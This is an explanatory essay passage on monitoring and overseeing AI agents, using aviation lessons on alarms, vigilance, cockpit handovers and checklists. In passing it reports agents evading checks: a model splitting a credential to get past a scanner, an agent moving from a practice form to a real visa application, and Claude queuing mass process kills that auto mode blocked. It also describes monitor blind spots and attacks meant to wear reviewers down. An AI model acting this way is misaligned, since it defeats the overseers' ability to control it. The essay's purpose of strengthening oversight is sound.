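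Suppose a developer checks an agent in batches of 10,000 runs and normally finds 20 out-of-scope actions per batch. Then the average rises to 25. The developer has set *k* to 2.5, half the increase worth catching, and the alarm level *h* to 20. If the next three batches contain 27, 23 and 30 out-of-scope actions, the sum goes from zero to 4.5, then 5, then 12.5. On average it grows by 2.5 per batch, so it reaches the alarm level in about eight batches. At the old rate the sum would tend to fall, but it can't go below zero, so a long run of low counts doesn't offset a later rise.

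A fixed limit of 35 actions per batch would seldom catch this change. If the actions occur independently, a batch exceeds 35 only about once in 44 when the average is 25. Lowering the limit to 30 would catch the rise after about seven batches, but it would cause a false alarm about once in 74 batches at the old rate. The cumulative sum would raise a false alarm only once in several hundred batches. The fixed limit is still worth keeping, because a sudden jump to 40 actions in one batch would exceed it immediately but add only 17.5 to the sum.

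Developers can choose *k* and *h* using the average run length, which the statistical software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. This number should be high when nothing has changed and low after a change. After a risky update, a developer can start the sum above zero, known in the statistics program JMP as a "head start". In the example, starting at 10 would cut the average wait from eight batches to about four.

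Both methods need a stable baseline, which an AI system may not have. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested drift detectors on long interactions with language models. With false alarms limited to 5%, the best configuration in one replay caught only 6.7% of the changes. The models' performance declined from the first turn, so there was no normal period for comparison. A rise in the count can also have a harmless cause, such as customers giving the agent harder tasks.

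### The cost of checking repeatedly

Each check is another chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is 51% after 14 independent checks and 92% after 50. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated indefinitely, even on a stable model.

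An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the requirement as P(τ < ∞) ≤ α, where τ is the time of the first alarm on a system that still behaves as expected, and α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising such an alarm.

One common design resembles a gambler who bets that the system has changed. The gambler starts with one unit of money. For each reading *x*(*t*), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the test multiplies the money by

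1 + λ(*t*) × (*x*(*t*) − baseline)

where λ(*t*) is the size of the bet. The test sets λ(*t*) before the reading arrives and keeps it small enough that the money can't go below zero. If the average reading is still at the baseline, the bets are fair and the money has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% limit, the alarm therefore sounds at 20 units. If the average has risen, the bets tend to win and the money grows towards that level.

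*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this method to an AI judge, a model that companies often use to score another model's output. The judge's provider may update it without notice, so Li had the judge regularly rescore the same 200 answers, which people had already scored. Because the answers and the human scores stayed the same, only a change in the judge could alter the gap between its scores and the human ones.

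On two datasets, a standard test repeated after every reading raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of unchanged streams, while the betting test did so in about 3%. The betting test also detected a real change of judge version in 97% and 83% of runs, compared with 8% and 40% for a method related to the cumulative sum and set to a similar false-alarm limit. But the betting test needed a lot of data. With only 50 human-scored answers and less frequent checks, it detected the same change in 7% of runs.

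An anytime-valid test can also be slow to raise an alarm. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a demonstration from the software library glide, simulated a customer-service assistant that made false statements in 28% of conversations, with an alarm threshold of 30%. Over 50 stable weeks, running a fresh test every week raised four false alarms, while the anytime-valid monitor raised none. In a second simulation, the true rate began to climb after week 15. The monitor did not raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate was about 55% and had been above the threshold for 20 weeks. The monitor averages every week since launch, so the good early weeks delayed the alarm.

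According to *What Changed?* (2026), if a monitor resets its reference data after each alarm, its limit on false alarms holds only until the next alarm. To limit false alarms over the system's whole life, the developer has to divide the false-alarm allowance among the periods between restarts, for example 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the second. The developer should also keep the original reference data, because treating a worse rate as normal after each alarm would bring back the creeping baseline.

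### Predicting a violation from the path so far

A count across thousands of runs can't stop a run that is going wrong now. An agent might leak private data through steps that each look acceptable, such as reading customer records, saving a summary and emailing it to someone outside the company. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor that tries to predict such a violation before it happens.

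After each step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A table *P*, estimated from past runs, gives the chance of moving from each level to each other level in one step. Multiplying *h* copies of the table together gives *P*ʰ, which contains the chance of reaching a violation within *h* steps. Starting from the mild level, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46% across all tasks, 85% in research and communication tasks, and under 5% in system administration and debugging. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each kind of task.

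The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 traces. They held back 72 traces for testing, 38 with a violation and 34 without.

| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| AI model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| AI model that also saw the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

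SafetyDrift warned an average of 3.7 steps ahead. There were few safe test runs, so its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%.

SafetyDrift's results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. All 100 research and communication traces ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, compared with only six of the other 157. A rule that flagged every research and communication task and every data-handling task, without looking at what the agent did, would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set and flagged 12% of the safe runs. That is about as good as SafetyDrift, though the rule could not be used to decide when to step in.

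The definition of a violation is also crude. The monitor records that an agent sent an email after opening a sensitive file but doesn't check the email's contents, so an agent that removed the private details could still count as a violator. Because much the same rules produced both the labels and the monitor's readings, the test can't show how well the monitor predicts real leaks.

Test pilots need to know that a manoeuvre is about to become unsafe while they can still stop it. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, used conformal prediction, which sets an alarm threshold from past cases so that the alarm misses no more than a chosen share of future ones. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre on aircraft with uncertain handling and collected 50 flights in which the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, their safety limit. They then trained a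 monitor to recognise the aircraft's condition a quarter of a second before the limit was reached.

The monitor predicts the aircraft's next state and scores it. A low score means the state looks more like the unsafe examples than the safe ones. If there are *N* unsafe examples and the pilot will accept a miss rate of ε, the monitor ranks the examples' scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at score number *k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Scores at or below it trigger an alert. With 50 examples and a 10% miss rate, 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th score. If a new unsafe flight resembles the 50 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 46 in 51 chance, or about 90%, of triggering the alert.

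In tests on 500 simulated flights, the miss rate stayed within the chosen maximum. The method beat every alternative except a simpler rule that compared the predicted acceleration directly with the 0.5 g limit, so it is most useful where nobody can specify such a limit, as is often the case with AI agents. The guarantee covers missed violations but not false alarms, and it assumes that future cases resemble past ones, an assumption that a model update can break. A quarter of a second also leaves a person barely enough time to react, even in an aircraft.

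### Rare harms produce mostly false alerts

A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts if the harm is rare. Suppose an agent completes one million runs and one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would give these results:

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
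| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alerts correctly flag a harmful run. At five minutes per alert, people would spend about 840 hours finding 90 harmful runs. SafetyDrift's false-positive rate of 11.8% would produce about 118,000 false alerts.

Better detection would barely help, since catching all 100 harmful runs would add only ten true alerts. To make half of the alerts real, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%. A second monitor that checks only the flagged runs could achieve much of this reduction. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the false alerts from about 10,000 to about 100, though the two monitors together would miss more harmful runs than the first alone.

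### How cockpits rank alerts

Airliners can report far more faults than a crew could handle at once, so their alerting systems rank them. On Airbus aircraft, a red warning with a repeating chime means that the crew must act immediately, such as for an engine fire. An amber caution with a single chime means that a fault can wait a little. The loss of a backup system brings up an amber message with no sound. If several systems fail together, the most serious failure appears first. During take-off and landing, the computers hold back many less urgent alerts to avoid distracting the crew.

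Even when alerts are ranked, a crew can still have many to work through. After an engine failure on Qantas flight 32 in 2010, the crew of the Airbus A380 received more than 80 alerts and needed over an hour to handle them.

A developer could rank an agent's alerts by how much harm the flagged action might do and whether anyone could undo it. Using a credential that nobody gave the agent might pause the run immediately, while a minor out-of-scope action might only add to the cumulative sum. False alarms limit how many alerts can trigger a pause. At a 1% false-alarm rate, automatic pauses would interrupt about 10,000 of every million harmless runs, compared with about ten at a rate of one in 100,000.

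Suppressing alerts is riskier for agents than for aircraft. Airbus engineers can decide in advance which faults can wait during take-off, and a faulty pump won't change its behaviour in response. An agent may find a route that raises no alert, as OpenAI's model did when it split a credential in two to get past a scanner. A developer who silences an alert during certain tasks should therefore still record and count it, so that a rise in silenced alerts can trigger a separate alarm.

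## People supervising automation

An alert helps only if someone notices it, understands it and still has time to act. On a long flight, the autopilot does nearly all the flying while the pilots watch it for hours with nothing going wrong. Many people now supervise AI agents in much the same way, approving requests or glancing at progress while the agent works.

People are poor at supervising automation for several reasons. They notice fewer rare signals the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement). They check a system less because it has been reliable (automation complacency). They lose skill at a task when the automation does all of it. They can also be wrong about which operating mode the automation is in, and so about what it will do next (mode confusion).

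### Why watching is hard

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the operator is usually left to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Operators who have seen the automation work well for a long time won't watch it closely either, an effect that Raja Parasuraman and others later studied in the laboratory. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers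 without taking them in.

Operators are asked to do some checking that no person can do. A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, then asks an operator to confirm that its decisions are correct. In practice, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over from automation requires skills that need practice. When an experienced plant operator changes a setting, the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time only watching, a former expert may perform like the novice. Long-haul pilots get little practice at flying by hand, most of it around take-off and landing. The captain of Air France flight 447 had flown 346 hours, with only 18 landings, in the six months before the crash, according to the BEA, France's accident investigation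 agency.

The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. In plants that people ran by hand, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time and is probably facing an unusual fault.

Automation can make this worse by correcting for a growing fault, which hides the trend from the operator until the automation can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. AI agents often do the opposite by looking for another way to finish when a step fails, as the model did when it switched from a broken practice form to the real visa application.

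### Air France 447

The flight left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. At about 2:02 UTC, the captain listened to the co-pilots' handover briefing and left the two of them in the cockpit. Eight minutes later the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Airbus A330's speed probes. The BEA used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

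| Time since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 11 s | The pilot monitoring says that they have lost the speeds and that the flight controls have changed to "alternate law". The nose rises to 11 degrees. |
| 31 s | The captain's-side speed display works again. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots and is still climbing. |
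| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying applies full thrust and raises the nose further. |
| 1 min 32 s | The pilot monitoring says "controls to the left" and takes over. The pilot flying takes control back almost immediately, with no callout (the short standard phrase that should announce it). |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. Within seconds the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
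| About 2 min 12 s | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speed readings return, and so does the stall warning. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea. Nobody survives. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The crew never identified the stall or connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

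The crew had not regained control by the time the instruments recovered. The captain's-side speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speed displays agreed about a minute after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was stalling near its highest point, about 38,000 feet.

The switch from normal law to alternate law was a change of mode. In normal law, an A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot keeps pulling back on the stick. Alternate law lacks that protection. The pilot monitoring read out the change within seconds, but the pilot flying kept making nose-up inputs, and nobody can know whether he understood that they could now stall the aircraft.

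The stall warning then misled the pilots. It stopped as the stall deepened, because the measured speed had fallen too low for the computers to treat as valid, and it started again when the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose. The captain entered the cockpit just before the warning stopped. He had less than three minutes to work out what had happened, whereas the plant operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves 15 to 30 minutes before taking over a process that was working normally.

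### What people miss when they approve an agent's actions

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or change a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. To test whether they had, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

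That decline looks like a vigilance decrement, although some testers may have just wanted to finish. Mistakes in the test environment would also have had no consequences for them, and developers may take more care with their own code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make a mode with fewer interruptions the default.

People catch a larger share of bad requests when such requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided on actions as they came up each saw seven overreaching ones and allowed 40.3% of them, compared with 86.4% in Anthropic's study. The tasks differed, so frequency may not be the whole reason. Participants who had written permission rules beforehand allowed 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their rules left for them to decide. The two groups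 weren't judging the same mix of actions, because the rules had already decided the others, but writing rules clearly didn't make people strict.

As users gain experience with an AI agent, they more often let it act without asking for approval. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, while experienced users do so in over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Some of that difference may be justified trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

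Errors are even harder to catch when they leave no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

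Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Supervisors therefore need programming skill, which erodes when they delegate the work to AI. One person the researchers interviewed beforehand said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

Agents also have modes, and users can lose track of them. Some coding tools let a user approve either a single action or a whole class of actions for the session or longer. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

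Someone who switches Claude Code from auto mode to manual approval to watch the agent more closely may end up with no check on some commands. In auto mode, a classifier (here, an AI monitor) checks each action in place of the user. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover any Python program. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves it.

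### When the request doesn't contain the answer

Closer attention wouldn't prevent every bad approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the request was uninformative in 31. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

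*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. The danger can lie in earlier steps, such as reading the customer records that an email then leaks.

Users can miss an agent's mistakes even when it shows them everything it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent that listed its steps, with summaries and screenshots. On three set tasks, participants and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. When one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

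The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than users of the old display were. The samples were small, but the last result suggests that how much users like an oversight tool is not a reliable measure of how well it works.

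### Layers of oversight in air traffic control

If one person can't reliably catch errors as they happen, an organisation can spread the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. One of its examples is air traffic control, where AI tools can predict where aircraft will go, warn of conflicts and suggest new routes.

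In the real-time layer, controllers compare these predictions with radar and flight strips, the slips that record each flight's details. They can override a suggestion or switch off a faulty function. Supervisors watch workload across several sectors of airspace and split a busy sector or merge quiet ones.

In the systemic layer, engineers and experienced controllers work over weeks to find out why the tool was wrong. They review logs of rejected suggestions and of intermediate values, such as the wind estimate behind a prediction, and can then retrain the tool or redesign the display. In the compliance layer, auditors check the system against regulations, demand evidence, and can suspend the system or require changes. Each layer passes information to the others, so a controller who keeps seeing false conflict alerts can get the software changed instead of ignoring them.

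Controllers oversee the AI while directing traffic, so they already understand the situation when a suggestion looks wrong. This is one advantage they have over someone approving an agent's commands. The framework is a way to plan and document oversight, but the air traffic example doesn't measure whether it prevents accidents.

For AI agents, the user or an automatic monitor would be the real-time layer. The developer could be the systemic layer, tracking rates of unauthorised actions across many runs, and outside auditors could handle compliance. These last two layers don't depend on anyone catching a particular action in time, but some harm may already have happened by the time the developer or auditors act.

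### How much time the supervisor has

The Air France crew had 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, but an agent may give its user no warning. An agent that makes a tool call every two seconds makes 1,800 in an hour, and a person who needs ten seconds to read each one would take five hours to review them. Some users also run several agents at once. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when he needs to.

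The number of actions an AI system takes can also understate how quickly it can do damage. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, but someone reviewing the log an hour later would have been too late to stop them.

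Bainbridge's advice for industrial plants applies well to supervising AI agents. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down and let people work out the fault afterwards. If a failure can develop within seconds and shutting down isn't an option, the response must be automatic and reliable. If such a response isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. Most agents, unlike aircraft in flight, can simply stop, so a developer can give the supervisor more time by pausing the agent before irreversible actions.

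### Who watches the monitor

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having an AI monitor do most of the watching. The company gave auto mode the same dangerous commands it had shown the testers.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands. Also requiring approval from the testers, who were tired, would have raised that only to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's.

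Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm fails, and the same question is an objection to replacing human monitors with AI. AI monitors can share blind spots with the agents they check, and they raise no alert when they miss an action. People still have to decide what the monitor should block, test it, and review a sample of the actions it allows.

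Looking for a classifier's failures is a better job for a person than approving commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested an Anthropic classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, then told Anthropic which ones it missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets. The testers were looking for failures and found them often, so they had little reason to stop paying attention. But such tests cover only the attacks that somebody thinks of.

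People may also judge approval requests better if they see fewer of them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. This would raise the share of requests that should be refused, though when harm is rare, most requests that reach reviewers will be harmless even with a good filter. The same document reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests. Limiting how many requests reach a person would help against those attacks too. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

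### Remedies from the cockpit

Pilots keep their skills up by flying by hand when conditions allow. Bainbridge suggested something similar for industrial plant operators, who would take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. Programmers could likewise write some code without an AI agent, but researchers don't appear to have tested whether this makes people better at supervising one.

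More research has looked at giving the supervisor an active part in the task. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests, so they seem to engage more with plans. But they may reject plans because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Extra involvement can also make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 experiment in which operators did worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

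Airlines train pilots for failures in simulators, where an instructor can fail an engine or an instrument without warning. Nobody can rehearse an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it would be a mistake to make real equipment fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

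The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to testing planned failures for AI oversight. Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Because every participant saw those results, practice may explain some of the gain. Participants also caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that immediately followed an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. With so few cases, the size of the drop is uncertain, but the results suggest that one obvious failure raises vigilance only briefly and that any training of this kind would need regular repetition.

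Pilots hand over control with a fixed exchange, in which one says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control". On Air France 447, each pilot took priority over the other's controls without a callout. Claude Code also hands control back to the user, returning to asking for approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The user, who may not have looked at the session for hours, then has to start making decisions just when the agent is repeatedly trying things it shouldn't. A useful handover message would list what the agent was trying to do, what the monitor blocked and what has already changed, but there is little sign that anyone has tested one.

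## Standard procedures and checklists

An airline's standard operating procedures are the written steps it expects every crew to follow, from the first switch at the gate to engine shutdown. They specify who does what, in what order and in which words, including the fixed words pilots use to hand over control. Large airlines often pair pilots who have never flown together, and shared procedures let each know what the other is about to do. They also make an omission easier to notice, because both pilots know which step should come next.

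A checklist covers the most important steps in a procedure. US regulations require airlines to give crews approved checks for starting the engines, taking off, landing and handling emergencies. These checks must be designed so that pilots don't have to rely on memory for what to check.

### Reading then doing, and doing then verifying

Pilots use checklists in two main ways. With a read-do checklist, they read each item aloud and carry it out before moving to the next. Airlines use this method mostly for emergencies, which crews seldom face. With a flow-then-check procedure, pilots set the controls from memory, working across the panels in a fixed pattern called a flow. They then use the checklist to confirm the most important settings.

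Most checklists work by challenge and response. Before landing, the pilot monitoring reads "landing gear". The pilot flying looks at the indicator, sees three green lights showing that the wheels are locked down, and answers "down, three green". The pilot monitoring then checks the indicator too.

*Cockpit Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1993) identifies two kinds of backup when pilots configure the aircraft from memory and then verify their work with a checklist. The checklist backs up the pilots' memory, and each pilot backs up the other. If the crew instead reads and does each item in one pass, the checklist no longer backs up their memory, so nothing else will prompt them to do an item they skip because of an interruption.

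Checklist designers disagree about how much to include. Pilots can't use a checklist to catch a mistake in a setting it leaves out, but they rush long lists or lose their place in them. Some older aircraft had 76 items to check before engine start, while Boeing's manual for the 757 listed only steps that would directly harm the flight if skipped, and left out anything the aircraft's computers already reported. Some airlines added items back because they didn't want to depend on the computers.

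### Memory items and the sterile cockpit

Some emergencies leave no time to find and read a checklist. Pilots memorize the first few actions for these, called memory items, and turn to the written checklist afterwards. If the cabin loses pressure, for example, they put on their oxygen masks before reading anything.

Memory items help only if the crew recognises the emergency. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurisation switch set to manual, probably because maintenance staff had left it that way. The crew missed the setting during their preparations and again on two checklists. When a horn sounded in the climb, they apparently mistook it for the take-off configuration warning, which used the same sound. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died when the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed.

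Procedures also depend on the crew's attention. In September 1974, Eastern Air Lines flight 212 crashed short of the runway in dense fog at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing 72 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots had lost track of their altitude, partly because they were chatting about unrelated subjects during the approach. In 1981 the FAA introduced what pilots call the sterile cockpit rule. During taxi, take-off and landing, and in any other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise, crews may do and discuss only what is needed to operate the aircraft safely.

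The sterile cockpit rule can also keep useful information from the pilots. In 1995 a flight attendant heard air leaking around a cabin door just after take-off but did not think to call the pilots, because the rule applied, and the door then came off. Japan Airlines has since given its cabin crews a list of reasons to call during take-off and landing, such as smoke or an unusual noise, and tells them to call even if they aren't sure.

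### How crews depart from checklists

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, interviewed pilots from seven airlines and searched three databases of accidents and incidents. They recorded the shortcuts crews took, without trying to estimate how often errors occurred. Some pilots touched the checklist card without picking it up, then recited it from memory. Others took the card out at night but left the light off. Some read out several items together and got several answers back. Pilots reading the challenges often kept their eyes on the card, so nobody checked the other pilot's answer.

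*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and wrote down every deviation he could see, however minor. He recorded 194 in the use of checklists, as well as others in monitoring and in flying the aircraft.

| Checklist deviation | Number |
|---|---|
| Using a flow-then-check procedure as a read-do list | 48 |
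| Answering without looking, answering before looking, or giving a wrong answer | 43 |
| Omitting an item or completing it only in part | 42 |
| Starting the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Reciting the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Failing to call for the checklist | 13 |

The most common deviation is to skip the flow, the set of actions a pilot performs before a checklist, and go straight to the checklist, which looks like a harmless shortcut. At one airline, the descent flow required the pilot monitoring to turn on the seat belt sign, check the pressurisation and scan the instruments for failure warnings. The checklist repeated only the first two, so a pilot who skipped the flow would complete the checklist correctly without scanning the instruments.

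Only 28 of the 194 deviations (14.4%) were caught. When a whole checklist was missing, the other pilot suggested it in 10 of 13 cases, but crews caught only one of the 48 cases in which a pilot had merged the flow with the checklist. A missing checklist is easier to notice than a badly performed one, which sounds much like one done well.

One of the airlines had 197 challenges and responses across its ten checklists, and each offered several ways to deviate, so the error rate was probably well under 1%. A minority of flights accounted for most of the deviations. There was only one observer, so nobody could test how reliable the counts were. He had to judge from the direction of pilots' heads whether they were looking at an item.

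Barshi (2021), in *Insight*, describes how repetition turns a checklist into a ritual, in which pilots say the words without taking in their meaning. Pilots may look at a switch and see the position they expect. After several flights in a day, they may also think they have set a control when they are remembering the previous flight. Carelessness explains few of these errors. Barshi, a NASA psychologist, was responding to a rise in checklist errors reported by pilots to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since those reports are voluntary, the rise could partly reflect a greater willingness to report.

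Interruptions cause crews to miss many checklist items, because a paper list can't show which items they have put off. In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines MD-82 stopped at 35,000 feet with plenty of fuel in the centre tank. The first officer had been running the climb checklist alone when the captain gave him another task and a radio call came in. He had probably never switched on the centre tank's pumps. The crew restarted the engines at 12,000 feet.

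Degani and Wiener suggest several simple remedies. Pilots should answer a challenge with the value they see, such as "30.10" for an altimeter, because it is too easy to say "set" or "checked" without looking. They should also point to or touch each control. The most critical items should come first, before an interruption is likely, and crews should check an item again if new information could have changed it. These remedies can conflict, since repeating critical items makes the list longer.

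### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, the crew of a Spanair MD-82 tried to take off from Madrid without extending the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft rose briefly and crashed beside the runway, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

The crew were late and repeating their preparations because they had already taxied out once and returned to the gate with a faulty temperature probe. According to Spain's accident investigators, the pilots did not set the flaps when they should have. As the first officer was about to reach the flaps on the next checklist, the captain told him to request permission to taxi, and neither pilot went back to that item. Just before take-off, the first officer read out the correct flap value, apparently without looking at the indicator. A horn that should have warned the crew when they applied take-off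 power did not sound, and the investigators could not establish why.

Two earlier flights, Northwest Airlines flight 255 in 1987 and Delta Air Lines flight 1141 in 1988, also crashed after trying to take off without flaps, and the warning system failed on both. The Delta crew had made every required callout, but the voice recorder showed less than a second between the challenge "flaps" and the answer, which was too little time to look at the flap lever, the dial and the light.

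The Spanair crew was supposed to have several independent chances to catch the mistake, but hurry and distraction weakened every check that depended on the pilots. Only the horn could have alerted them regardless of what they expected to see.

### Normalisation of deviance

A crew that skips a check usually lands safely because the switches were already set correctly. Nothing shows the pilots that they have lost a protection, and the shortcut can become a habit. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, damage that the design did not allow for. Each time, the shuttle returned safely and engineers found reasons to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed in cold weather and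 seven astronauts died.

Widespread departure from a rule can also mean that the rule is bad. In most cases Berman observed, crews performed one flow-then-check descent procedure as a read-do list, which suggested that the prescribed method might not suit the work. The rule that pilots call out when they are 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude has a similar problem. Crews missed that callout or made it late about a third of the time, sometimes because they were answering air traffic control.

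In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, published in the magazine of the independent Flight Safety Foundation, Berman and Dismukes (2010) advised airlines to define what each procedure is for and find out whether pilots can perform it reliably on a real flight. They thought that just telling pilots to follow procedures as written was unlikely to help. If pilots can't perform a procedure reliably, the airline can rewrite it, or downgrade it to a recommendation so that breaking it doesn't become normal.

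Downgrading a rule to a recommendation has risks too. If an airline only recommends abandoning a bad approach, some pilots will continue much too close to the ground. But if it forbids continuing while rewarding crews for arriving on time, pilots may conclude that it isn't serious about its other rules either. An airline that wants no exceptions to a rule therefore has to enforce it even when that causes delays.

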